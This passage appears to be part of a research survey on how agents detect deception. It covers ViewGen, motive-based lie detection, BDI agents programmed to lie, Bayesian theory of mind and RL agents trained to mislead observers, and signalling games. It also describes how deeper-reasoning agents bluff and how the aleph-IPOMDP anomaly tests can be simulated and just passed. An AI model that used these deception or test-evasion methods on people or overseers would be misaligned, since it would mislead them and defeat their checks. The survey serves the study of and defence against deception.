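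But this count includes sets that nobody could describe, so we might settle for a model that covers only what the players can express. Brandenburger and Keisler show that even this is impossible if the players' language includes ordinary first-order logic, with "not", "and", "every" and "some", and can refer to which states each player considers possible. Every such model has a hole, meaning a statement about one player that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes. In each model, at least one of six fairly simple statements is a hole. The six include "Bob rules out nothing" and "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

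Yamada compares this with Moore's sentence, which is impossible to believe only for agents that are consistent and have access to their own beliefs. Consistency alone makes the sentence about Ann and Bob impossible to believe, so the paradox would remain even if the players were worse at knowing their own beliefs, as in the example about rain.

Several weaker requirements avoid the result. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which a player can believe, though not necessarily assume, every statement that is true in some state. They also find models that are complete for only one player, and models that are complete for both if the language has no word for "not", though such a language would be poorly suited to describing lies. For tracking someone like Bob, it is probably enough that he can believe each statement, since no ordinary deception depends on what he assumes in this strict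 sense.

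## Telling a deception from an honest error

Suppose Ann tells Bob that the key is in the drawer, but he has already looked there and found it empty. He believes her statement is false, but he has to work out why she made it. She may be lying, or she may not know that the key is gone. If she watched him search the drawer, she may be joking. Bob should correct her if she is mistaken, but if she is lying, he might do better to find out what she wants before telling her that he has looked. Her words are the same in every case, so he has to choose between these explanations based on what he already believes about her.

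### How ViewGen decides

Mark Lee and Yorick Wilks used ViewGen, a program that models other people's beliefs, to tell deception from honest error. ViewGen attributes beliefs in two ways. In default ascription, it copies its own beliefs into its model of another person unless there is contrary evidence. Stereotypical ascription needs a trigger. For example, once someone is identified as a doctor, ViewGen attributes medical knowledge to her.

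If ViewGen plays Bob and Ann tells him p ("the key is in the drawer"), the program tries to add to Bob's beliefs that Ann believes p and wants him to believe it. A separate rule adds p itself, but only if Bob has no evidence against p and considers Ann a reliable source. ViewGen can therefore interpret a statement that Bob believes is false.

Whether Bob judges Ann to be mistaken or deceptive depends on what he believes about her beliefs. Lee's *Belief ascription in mixed initiative dialogue* gives the conditions for each, and Lee's joint work with Wilks adds the condition for a non-literal remark.

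| Verdict | What Bob believes |
|---|---|
| Ann is mistaken | B_b ¬p ∧ B_b B_a p |
| Ann is deceiving him | B_b ¬p ∧ B_b B_a ¬p |
| Ann means something else | B_b ¬p ∧ B_b B_a ¬p ∧ B_b B_a B_b B_a ¬p |

If Bob saw Ann take the key, he has evidence that she believes ¬p, so the program does not draw its usual conclusion that she believes what she says. It then adds that she wants him to believe that she believes p.

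The last row adds Ann's belief that Bob knows she knows the key is gone. She can't be mistaken, because she knows the key is gone. She is probably not lying either, because she would expect Bob to recognize the lie. So the program looks for a conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something a speaker conveys without stating it.

In Lee and Wilks's example, a computer system tells Simon that it has just deleted a subdirectory, and he replies that David will be happy. The system believes that the deletion will make David unhappy, and that Simon thinks so too. It reasons as follows:

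1. Simon has heard about the deletion, so he must expect David to be unhappy. This blocks the usual conclusion that he believes what he said, so he isn't mistaken.
2. Simon can work out that the system expects David to be unhappy too. He therefore can't be hoping that it will take his word for the opposite.
3. He must mean something else. The system looks for a goal that would explain the remark, and finds that Simon wants it to believe that David will *not* be happy. The remark was ironic.

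Step 2 stops one level short of the condition in the table. It shows that Simon doesn't expect the system to believe his words, but not that he expects it to realize that he doesn't believe them either. He might still want to appear ignorant of what David is like, just as the crime boss wanted his undercover agent to think the boss suspected nothing. The full condition can also give the wrong result. If a guilty witness denies everything despite overwhelming evidence, knowing that nobody believes him, ViewGen would classify his denial as something like irony.

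Lee and Wilks admit that their definition of deception is too strict for all but the simplest cases. To recognise a lie, Bob must already have a belief about what Ann believes. Usually he has only his own belief that the key is gone, so he can't tell whether she is lying or mistaken. Default ascription doesn't help, because if Bob copied his own beliefs to Ann and treated them as evidence of what she believes, every disagreement would look like a lie. Skilled deceivers may also go beyond a single false statement, by preparing for it with an earlier claim or by steering the conversation away from the subject. The definitions therefore work better for ruling out deception in a friendly conversation than for finding it in a hostile one.

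ViewGen checks for evasion by comparing what the speaker does with the shortest plan it can find for the same goal. If the speaker takes a detour, ViewGen searches for another goal that would explain it. Lee's example is a patient who changes the subject unnecessarily to avoid a difficult question.

An agent needs to correct only some honest errors. In a dialogue that Lee describes, a patient says "stomach" when he means his lower abdomen, and the program can leave this uncorrected. Later he says he was told that an inflamed appendix is never serious. That belief is dangerous, so the program interrupts its questions to correct him.

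### Looking for a motive

If Bob doesn't know what Ann believes, he can ask what she would gain by misleading him. *Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) shows how this can help with two similar conversations in an emergency department. In one, a patient with a headache says he is allergic to Tylenol but that Vicodin helped last time. Both drugs contain acetaminophen, so he should be allergic to Vicodin too. In the other, he says he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin helped, which is the same contradiction because both are ibuprofen.

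Vicodin also contains a narcotic, which gives the first patient a possible motive other than pain relief. Motrin contains no narcotic, so the doctor can assume that the second patient has mixed up the brand names or misremembered an allergic reaction.

Bridewell and Isaac describe a naive doctor who records whatever her patient says as her own belief. When she notices a contradiction, she can prescribe something else, but she cannot represent the possibility that he is lying. A sceptical doctor records each statement only as something the patient wants her to believe. The program they propose starts out like the naive doctor. If it finds both a contradiction and a possible ulterior motive, it stops believing the suspect statements and whatever it inferred from them, and records them instead as things the patient wants it to believe. It still aims to treat him, and may now recommend a rehabilitation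 clinic.

Requiring both signs is sensible, since many honest patients want a prescription and anyone can confuse drug names. But an addict can confuse them too, so both signs don't prove a lie. A more careful liar would not mention Tylenol, and the program would not detect the lie.

The motive may also be impossible to determine. In Münchausen syndrome by proxy, a parent or other carer invents or causes a child's symptoms, typically because of a psychological need that doctors can't identify. In Bridewell and Isaac's example, a doctor examines a healthy girl whose mother insists that the girl is ill and asks for an X-ray. The doctor keeps the mother's claims separate from the examination results and infers that the mother wants an unnecessary test. This inference leads the doctor to diagnose the syndrome, and only then to conclude that the mother was deceiving her.

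A motive is hard to see when the same action would also make sense for an innocent reason. A virtual plan, which the deceiver only pretends to follow, works this way. *Analysis of Interacting Plans* (Bruce, 1979) breaks one example, the fox's invitation to breakfast, into steps: the rooster accepts, leaves the tree, goes to the fox's house and eats. The fox needs him only to leave the tree, which is a step in both the pretended plan and the real one. The other steps are there to make leaving the tree look safe, so they have to resemble an ordinary invitation as closely as possible.

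The rooster uses the same method. Asking to bring a friend is a normal response to an invitation, and the fox doesn't mind because he still expects to get the rooster. The rooster is only pretending to be deceived, which Bruce calls double deception. A suspicious listener could ask which step the speaker really needs (for the patient with the headache, the prescription) and what else that step would achieve.

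Gregory Taylor approached the problem from the deceiver's side in 1984. He listed eight ways to change what someone does by deceiving them:

| Type of deception | Example or method |
|---|---|
| Spoil an object | Say that the pie is rotten, so that the other person leaves it for you. |
| Remove a simple condition | Get the person away from a place they need to be, or deprive them of an object or fact they need. |
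| Challenge | Bet your son that he isn't strong enough to empty the trash with one arm. |
| Demonstration | Ask a robin with a worm in its mouth to sing. |
| Familiar activity | Begin something the person often does, and stop once they have done the part you want. |
| Better goal | Tell them about something they would rather do. |
| Distraction | Point out money on the ground. |
| Crisis | Warn them that their health is in danger. |

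He added five ways to make a deception believable. The deceiver can say that other people believe or do the same thing, pay a compliment, offer a favour, claim expertise, or invent an experience and back it up with details. For example, a woman who wants a man to think she was once engaged might wear a locket with another man's picture in it.

In Taylor's main example, John and his sister Mary want to watch different television programmes on the only set. Mary's plan requires her to be near the television, so John gets her to leave the room by offering her a better goal, seeing the actor Robert Redford at the theatre. He makes this believable by saying he has seen several other girls going. His story has so little to do with the television that Mary is unlikely to see the connection, and she thinks he is doing her a favour.

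The eight types and five supports give 40 combinations, though Taylor thought only a few would be acceptable in most situations. He also mentioned a class of more complex deceptions that he didn't break down. He was writing a program to create deceptions, but listeners could use the list in reverse by asking which of their own plans a remark would stop and who would benefit. The answers can only suggest a motive for deception, since a remark that the pie is rotten may be true.

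### Sorting statements by belief and motive

In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, Isaac and Bridewell (2014) distinguish deceptive statements from sincere ones by whether the speaker has an ulterior motive, which they define as a goal that the speaker puts above the norm of saying only what one believes. The speaker can have such a motive without breaking the norm. For example, a patient who wants Vicodin to sell on the black market may also have a real headache.

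The main example is set at an office water cooler. Jones says he has heard that Smith is going to be promoted, and Pratt replies, in cruder terms, that this is what flattering the boss gets you. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion. How Jones should interpret the reply depends on what he thinks Pratt believes and whether he suspects an ulterior motive.

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
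|---|---|---|
| Smith earned it | lie | slip of the tongue |
| Pratt has no view | bullshit | ignorance |
| Flattery got Smith promoted | paltering | false belief |

If Pratt is ignorant or mistaken, Jones can give him evidence that Smith deserved the job. If Pratt is lying, Jones needs to find out why. Pratt may want to start a feud between Jones and Smith so that he can be promoted. If Pratt is bullshitting, evidence wouldn't help, because he doesn't care whether what he says is true.

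Isaac and Bridewell also discuss pandering, or saying what you think your listener wants to hear. If a politician in Detroit says that Michigan has beautiful trees because he thinks his audience wants him to believe it, he is pandering, even if he does believe it. To recognise pandering, the listener needs a belief about what the speaker thinks the listener wants the speaker to believe.

Paltering, or misleading by a true statement, doesn't fit neatly into the table. In Isaac and Bridewell's example, Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion but mentions Smith's flattery, which is real, to suggest that Smith didn't earn it. Pratt believes what he literally says but not what he implies, so a program that records only the implied claim would put him in the top row as a liar. If Pratt instead sincerely believed that the promotion was undeserved and said so to cause trouble, the table would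 also classify this as paltering. But he wouldn't be trying to give Jones a belief that he himself thinks is false, so he wouldn't be deceiving anyone under the definition adopted here.

To use the classification, Jones would first rule out the categories that are unlikely in the context. Bullshit, for example, is common at a water cooler but less likely on the witness stand. He would then decide how much he needs to know. An emergency doctor may need to know only whether a patient is lying. A family doctor may also need to know whether the patient is selling Vicodin or addicted to it, because an addict needs treatment.

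Evidence about either Pratt's belief or his motive leaves Jones with less to work out. If Pratt was away last month and can't know why Smith was promoted, Jones only has to work out whether Pratt has an ulterior motive. If Jones already knows that Pratt wants to cause trouble, he only has to work out what Pratt believes. Isaac and Bridewell offer this as a rough procedure. Their framework can represent each of Jones's possible conclusions, but it lacks the inference rules a program would need to reach them.

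### The same acts in logic

Comparing the definitions of Sakama and colleagues shows that a hearer can observe little of a dishonest act. In these definitions, p is again "the key is in the drawer", and q is a true statement that suggests p.

| Ann's act | Communicates | Believes | Intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | C_ab p | B_a p | I_a B_b p |
| Lie | C_ab p | B_a ¬p | I_a B_b p |
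| Lie about her own belief | C_ab p | B_a ¬p | I_a B_b B_a p |
| Intentional bullshit | C_ab p | ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p | I_a B_b p |
| Withholding | ¬C_ab ¬p | B_a ¬p | I_a ¬B_b ¬p |
| Half-truth | C_ab q ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p | B_a q ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ ¬B_a B_b p ∧ B_a B_b(q → p) | I_a B_b q ∧ I_a B_b p |

Bob can observe only what Ann communicates, which is the same in the first four rows. To conclude that she lied, he has to believe everything in the second row, including the parts about her mind. Bullshit can also be unintentional in this system. For example, a financial adviser paid by the hour may recommend shares without caring whether the client believes they are the best choice.

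Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* defines a liar more simply, as someone who states something he knows to be false. Sartre's prisoner, who meant to lie to his interrogators but told them the truth by accident, would not count as a liar under this definition, because he could not have known that a true statement was false.

Several results in Sakama and colleagues' logic are useful to someone in Bob's position. Every lie is also a case of withholding. When Ann lies that the key is in the drawer, she doesn't tell Bob that it is gone, and she doesn't want him to believe that it is. A lie combined with a true statement is still a lie. A job applicant who says that she can type and write technical documents is lying if she knows that she can't write them. She may still be sincere about typing, so exposing the lie doesn't show that she can't type.

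They also prove that nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs, because the logic gives agents access to what they do and don't believe. For the same reason, nobody can be honestly mistaken about them. If Ann says "I believe the key is in the drawer" and doesn't believe it, she believes her statement is false. Bob could therefore rule out an honest error by asking her what she believes instead of where the key is. He would still need evidence about whether her answer was true. The method is also less reliable with people, who can be wrong about their own beliefs.

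Sakama and colleagues also rank the acts. They advise agents to prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lying, whenever the preferred act would achieve the same objective. They suggest that if agents follow these rules, one caught telling a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. That seems optimistic, because an agent that follows the rules tells a half-truth whenever it is enough, so catching it doing so doesn't show what it would do if only a lie would work.

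### A buyer who distrusts the truth

Programmers have built agents that deceive. Many of these agents use a belief-desire-intention design, which keeps separate records of what an agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) created an agent that can lie, bullshit and deceive, but it acts as if it were certain of everything. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) added uncertainty and wrote the agents in Jason, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents.

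In their example, a car dealer called Donald believes that a car is unsafe but wants a buyer called Ivan to conclude that he should buy it. Ivan will conclude this if he believes the car is safe, so he asks Donald whether it is. Donald tries each possible answer on his model of Ivan and finds that only "it is safe" leads to the conclusion he wants.

He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers: Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at judging that trust, and his confidence in his model of Ivan. If each is 0.8, the result is about 0.51. A reckless dealer lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, but a cautious one lies only if it is at least 0.75. A sceptical buyer believes what he hears if his trust is at least 0.75, and a credulous one if it is at least 0.25. With these numbers, a reckless Donald lies, and even a sceptical Ivan believes him.

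Suppose instead that Donald is cautious and Ivan's trust is only 0.4. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, so Donald decides not to risk a lie and truthfully says the car is unsafe. Ivan is sceptical and doesn't trust him, so he believes the opposite, that the car is safe, and concludes that he should buy it. Donald has got what he wanted by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and warn that scepticism can help a deceiver.

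This isn't deception under the definition adopted here, because Donald did not intend it. Ivan also mistakenly treats every answer he distrusts as a lie. If he stayed undecided instead, he would not conclude that he should buy the car. Bob would make the same mistake if he ranked lies first for anything Ann says about the key. The problem isn't limited to sceptics, since a credulous Ivan also makes this mistake if his trust falls below 0.25.

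Ivan's records make the mistake harder to trace. Jason labels each belief with its source, and under Sarkadi and colleagues' rule for distrusted answers, the belief that the car is safe is labelled with Donald's name, although he said it was unsafe. If Ivan later checked why he had bought an unsafe car, he would blame Donald for a lie that Donald never told.

In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, Donald assumes that Ivan will believe whatever answer he gives, so he can't exploit Ivan's distrust by telling the truth on purpose. Ivan can't simulate Donald's reasoning at all. The researchers leave that ability, which would let him detect deception, to future work.

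### Wise men who lie

Assuming that everyone is honest can also lead to the wrong answer. *Toward a Unified Model of Deception* (Rose, 1985) shows this with the wise men puzzle, a standard test for programs that reason about belief. A king paints a white dot on the forehead of each of his three advisers and tells them that at least one dot is white. Each can see the others' dots but not his own. The king asks each in turn what colour his dot is. The first two say they don't know, and the third then correctly says that his is white.

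The third man supposes that his dot is black. The second man would then have known that his own dot was white, because if both were black, the first man would have seen two black dots and known his own colour. The second man didn't know, so the third man's dot must be white.

In Rose's version, the king replaces the first two advisers with deceivers and repaints the dots. The first and third men have white dots, and the second has a black one. The first man says "white" and the second says "black". The third man assumes that they are honest. If the third dot were white, the first man could not have known his own colour, so the third man concludes that his dot is black. The second man's answer seems to confirm this, but the third man is wrong, and the king banishes him.

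The king had warned him about the other two. Everyone knows that the first man may or may not lie, and that the second always lies but believes everyone else. Rose counts it as a lie to say anything one doesn't believe. The third man should have reasoned like this:

1. If my dot is black, the first man saw two black dots and was honest when he said that his was white. If mine is white, he couldn't have known his colour, so he lied.
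2. Suppose mine is black. The second man believed the first, so he must have concluded that his own dot was black.
3. But he always lies, so he would not have said "black". He did say it, so my dot is white and the first man lied.

In Sakama and colleagues' terms, the first man was bullshitting, because he had no belief about his colour. His answer happened to be true, so the third man could not have caught him by checking the colour of his dot.

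The story works only if the second man overlooks something. He can see that the third man's dot is white, so he could have worked out that the first man didn't know his own colour. Rose has him believe the first man anyway and remain unsure only about his own dot. If he drew every conclusion that followed from his beliefs, he would reach a contradiction, like the credulous hearer who learns the truth after a lie.

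If the first man had said "white" because of an honest error in his reasoning, the third man's original argument would have led him to the same wrong answer. Rose calls this unintentional deception.

The correct solution also depends on knowing exactly how the second man behaves. If he lied only some of the time, he might have said "black" because he believed the first man and thought his own dot was black, or he might have had no idea and lied. Both explanations would fit what the third man had seen and heard, so the third man should have told the king that he didn't know.

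## Detecting deception when the evidence is uncertain

ViewGen could classify Ann as a liar only if it already represented what she believed. Even if Bob has no belief about what Ann believes, he can give each possible explanation of her statement a probability and use Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of those that make the evidence more likely.

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that the key is in the drawer, and someone tells him it is there. He knows that 5% of speakers are deceivers, who always say "drawer", and that honest speakers are right 90% of the time.

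- If the key is in the drawer, the chance of hearing "drawer" is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905.
- If the key is gone, the chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

Bob's belief that the key is in the drawer therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.145), or about 0.86. If nobody ever deceived, it would have risen to 0.9, so the presence of a few deceivers makes little difference at this stage.

Bob then opens the drawer and finds it empty. Deceivers account for 0.05 of the 0.145 probability of a false report, so the chance that this speaker is a deceiver is now 0.05 / 0.145, or about 0.34. An honest error is still almost twice as likely, because honest speakers are much more common. A second false report would raise the chance of deception to about 0.84, provided that honest speakers make their mistakes independently. If an honest speaker would repeat the same misunderstanding, Bob learns nothing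 new from the second report.

A true report does not prove that the speaker is honest either. If the key had been in the drawer, the chance that the speaker was a deceiver would have risen slightly, to about 5.5%, because a deceiver who always says "drawer" is never wrong when the key is there.

If Bob initially assigns zero probability to the speaker being a deceiver, that probability stays at zero however many false reports he hears. If he starts at one in a million instead, each independent false report multiplies the odds that the speaker is a deceiver by ten, and after six he thinks the speaker is about as likely to be a deceiver as not.

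### Reading beliefs from actions

Bob can also learn from what Ann does. Bayesian theory of mind treats her beliefs and goals as hidden causes of her actions. For each combination of belief and goal, the observer works out how someone who had them would probably act, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Researchers call the method inverse planning because the observer works back from actions to beliefs and goals, the reverse of what a planner does.

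Suppose that after Bob finds the drawer empty, Ann quietly carries her coat to her own room. If someone hiding the key is four times as likely to do this as someone who isn't, the chance that she is a deceiver rises from 0.34 to about 0.68. This gives Bob the evidence about her beliefs that ViewGen needed, without relying on her word. The inference still depends on his guess about her goals, since a tidy person might have moved the coat too.

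Anyone who knows that observers reason this way can give them something misleading to observe. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to do this in a game where soldiers don't know which team the others are on. A red soldier tries to kill a general whom the blue soldiers want to rescue. For each action, the red soldier estimates the factor ρ by which an observer would multiply the probability that it is red, and receives a bonus of −log ρ.

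For example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldier is red. The soldier does something that a red soldier would do 10% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Then ρ is 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.24, and the observer's suspicion falls from 20% to about 5%. The bonus is about 1.4. The soldier also has to estimate what the observer can see, since shooting towards the general reveals nothing to an observer who doesn't know the general is there. The bonus made agents better at deceiving others and improved their results in the game. The calculation assumes that observers know how each role behaves and update by Bayes' rule, and it goes no further than second-order theory of mind.

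Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace*, tested whether people plant evidence in this way and whether others see through it. In their scenes, one of two flatmates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back. Their model has four characters, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- A naive suspect takes the shortest path.
- A naive detective assumes this and blames whoever was more likely to pass the place where the crumbs fell.
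- A sophisticated suspect accepts a longer path if it makes a naive detective less likely to blame him.
- A sophisticated detective allows for such detours.

In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths to and from the fridge for both flatmates in nine apartments. Half were just fetching a snack. The other half were stealing one from a third flatmate and wanted to avoid leaving obvious evidence. The thieves' return paths were about two tiles longer on average, while the paths to the fridge were similar in length, as we would expect if people were thinking about the crumbs, which fell only on the way back. The model had predicted a detour of about four and a half tiles.

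Another 100 people played detective in 27 scenes and marked their verdicts on a slider between the two suspects. Those who knew that the thief was trying not to look guilty gave answers about 10 points closer to "uncertain", on a scale from −50 to 50. The recursive model fitted their answers well, but a simple formula based on the suspects' distances from the fridge and the crumbs fitted them better. People can plan a deception, but these results give little reason to think that the detectives reasoned about the thief's plan, since they may just have trusted the crumbs less.

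### How deep an agent can look

The crumb model covers a single theft. An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly also has to plan ahead and consider how its actions will affect what the partner believes.

The usual starting point is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, how likely each action is to change one state into another, what the agent may observe in each state, and the rewards it receives. The agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes.

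*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which one door hides a tiger and the other hides a prize. An agent gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. It can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. By that standard, Bob's 86% confidence in the drawer would be too low to act on.

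If a second agent can also open doors, an ordinary POMDP represents that agent's actions as noise, for instance as a 10% chance each turn that a given door opens by itself, so the first agent can't learn anything about the other's habits. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, the first agent is also uncertain about which model of the other agent is correct. Each model contains what the other has observed, how it turns observations into actions, and how the environment supplies those observations.

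Some of these models are "subintentional", such as one in which the other agent chooses every action with equal probability. In an "intentional" model, the other agent has beliefs, preferences and abilities, and acts rationally on them. The modelling agent therefore updates its beliefs about the world and the other agent's mind together. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer this to looking for an equilibrium, because a game can have several equilibria and an equilibrium doesn't specify how to respond to a partner who departs from it.

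Intentional models create a regress, since Ann's beliefs may include beliefs about Bob's beliefs about her. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the usual way to end it. With S for the physical states and M for the possible models of the other agent j, the states that agent i considers at each depth are:

- IS(i, 0) = S
- IS(i, k) = S × M(j, k − 1), for k of 1 or more

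At depth 0, Bob has beliefs only about things like the key. At depth 1, he also has beliefs about a depth-0 Ann. At depth 2, he has beliefs about a depth-1 Ann, who has beliefs about a depth-0 Bob. Each level adds work because planning and interpretation depend on each other. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that an agent has to simulate how its actions may change the other's beliefs before it can choose well, and has to work out what the other would plan before it can interpret the other's actions.

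An agent of depth k can therefore model others only up to depth k − 1. Suppose Bob has depth k and Ann has depth k + 1. Ann plans by simulating Bob at depth k, including his current reasoning. To represent her correctly, Bob would need a model of her that contained a complete model of himself, which would contain his model of her, and so on. A faster computer wouldn't help him, because the limit comes from building each level out of the one below. A designer can give Bob another level, but someone else can do the same for Ann.

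### How a deeper agent exploits a shallower one

In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) show how much an agent gains from the extra level and propose a defence against deception. They number the levels from −1, at which an agent doesn't model others at all.

Their main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

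A receiver of depth 0 considers three possible kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two try to make a profit, defined as keeping more than 0.1 for one and more than 0.5 for the other. These two start with low offers and raise them when the receiver refuses, so the receiver does better by refusing for a while. A random sender doesn't react to refusals, so the best response is to accept every offer.

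A sender of depth 1 can simulate all this, so it poses as a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple profit-seeking sender would hardly ever make. After the receiver concludes that the offers are random, the sender cuts them sharply. The receiver continues to accept, and the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects it to.

The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly. A random sender is just as likely to make 12 offers of 0.1 as any other particular series of 12 offers, so the low offers never look unusual for a random sender. Bayes' rule compares the explanations on the receiver's list, but it doesn't check whether all of them are bad.

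### Noticing that something is wrong

The defence adds that check. For each kind of opponent on its list, the agent runs two tests:

- Behaviour: is this how such an opponent would act? If the opponent's actions don't depend on what has happened so far, the agent compares how often each action has occurred with how often it should have. Otherwise it simulates 200 series of actions, compresses them with the ordinary file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real series compresses unusually well or badly. Repeated low offers compress too well to look random.
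- Reward: is the agent earning what it would earn against such an opponent? Accepting every offer from a random sender should bring in about 6 units over 12 rounds. Offers of 0.1 would bring in only 1.2.

If an opponent type fails either test, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the agent concludes that it can't model its opponent and stops trying to predict them. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every further offer, a policy known as a grim trigger. Refusing costs the receiver money as well as the sender, but a sender that reasons more deeply can foresee the refusals and has a reason not to provoke them.

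The deeper senders went on posing as random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The receiver's own winnings give a less flattering picture:

| Sender | Receiver's average per round without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1, wants to keep more than 0.1 | 0.1 | above 0.1 with most settings, about 0.2 at best |
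| Depth 1, wants to keep more than 0.5 | 0.1 | below 0.1, except with the most lenient settings |
| Really random | 0.5 | about 0.4 with lenient settings, less with strict ones |

Against the sender with the higher threshold, the split becomes fairer mainly because both sides lose. The last row shows the chance of wrongly breaking off with a random sender, which stayed below 50% with the most lenient settings and came close to 100% with strict ones. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is too aggressive and that no single setting was best against all three senders.

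They also tested a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. The row player may know which one applies, but the column player never does, and neither sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. The numbers in the tables are the row player's winnings.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
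| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose they are playing game 1 and the row player knows it:

1. A row player who doesn't model others prefers the top row, which has the higher average. A column player of depth 0 infers that this is game 1 and chooses the middle column, so nobody wins anything.
2. A row player of depth 1 opens with the bottom row, as if this were game 2. The column player is taken in and chooses the left column, which costs him 4 a round.
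3. A column player of depth 2 recognises the bluff. He chooses the right column while the row player is on the bottom row, and wins 2 a round. The row player can't imagine an opponent who has seen through her, so she puts his choices down to chance.
4. If she has the defence, she notices that no column player she can model would keep choosing the right column. Only the behaviour test can help her here, since she can't see the payoffs. She switches to the row whose worst result is least bad, which is the top one. He goes back to the middle column, and both get 0.

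She never works out that he has seen through her bluff, but she stops losing.

### What the defence does about the depth limit

Alon and colleagues claim that a victim can realise it is being deceived even if it can't understand how. Their simulations support this, but the victim discovers only that the behaviour it sees doesn't fit any type of agent it considers possible. It can conclude that an agent that reasons more deeply is deceiving it only because Alon and colleagues assume that its list of possible agents has no flaw other than limited depth of reasoning.

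Without that assumption, the alarm has other possible causes. The partner may have made a mistake, or the agent may have started with the wrong expectations. Unexpected generosity also triggers the reward test, unless the designer disables that part of it. If Bob used this method, he might stop dealing with Ann whether she had lied to him, was confused, or had been kinder than he expected. *AVCORP* (2026) argues that effective detection requires working out what the other player wants the agent to believe, and why. The ℵ agent doesn't work this out, so it can only retaliate or play safe.

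The defence doesn't remove the depth limit either. A deeper agent can simulate the tests and behave so that it just passes them, as the senders did. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) concede in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, that the defence is something else deeper agents can manipulate. But they add that it limits what those agents can gain, which seems to be its real achievement. A sender who imitates a random sender perfectly will escape detection, but she will have to make random offers, so the receiver loses nothing. To profit, she has to depart from the imitation at some point.

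Deterrence also requires the deceiver to know about the threat. A sender who didn't expect the grim trigger would set it off, and both players would lose the remaining rounds.

A victim that reasons more deeply about other agents can become too suspicious. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarises earlier work on a buyer who pretends to prefer the item she likes less, so that the seller will misjudge what she wants. A seller who reasons deeply enough to expect this learns to ignore her behaviour, including whatever it honestly reveals. In other games, agents that reasoned very deeply saw intentions in random or harmless behaviour, which Alon compares to paranoia.

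### When a rational receiver can still be fooled

In these examples, the victim misunderstands its opponent. In signalling games, even a receiver who understands the situation perfectly can be deceived. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, which the receiver acts on. In equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

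In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. By this definition, nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages. Deception also can't occur in equilibrium if both players know everything relevant, but it can if the sender has private information.

The key example shows what a few deceivers can do and what happens when there are too many. In the table, the share of deceivers varies, and Bob always knows it.

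| Share of speakers who are deceivers | Bob's belief in "drawer" after the report | Chance that the speaker is a deceiver if the report is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 |

When 5% of speakers are deceivers, Bob's confidence is exactly right on average. Of every 100 times he hears "drawer", the key is there about 86 times. In about a third of the other 14 cases, a deceiver has fooled him. Bob knows this happens but can't tell when. Because most speakers are honest, he would do worse if he stopped listening, and this lets the deceivers succeed.

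If everyone always says "drawer", Bob learns nothing and keeps his original belief, so the message gives him no false belief. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Sobel notes that one always exists when messages don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can check them. A deceiver hopes instead that Bob wrongly thinks all speakers are honest, which would make him 90% sure when he should be 50% sure.

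A receiver can also learn everything a liar knows. If Ann always says "drawer" when the key is in her coat and "coat" when it is in the drawer, and Bob knows this, he always finds the key even though everything she says is false. Sobel proves that in games where messages don't directly affect payoffs, any equilibrium in which messages influence the receiver has an equivalent in which the sender's strategy is dishonest.

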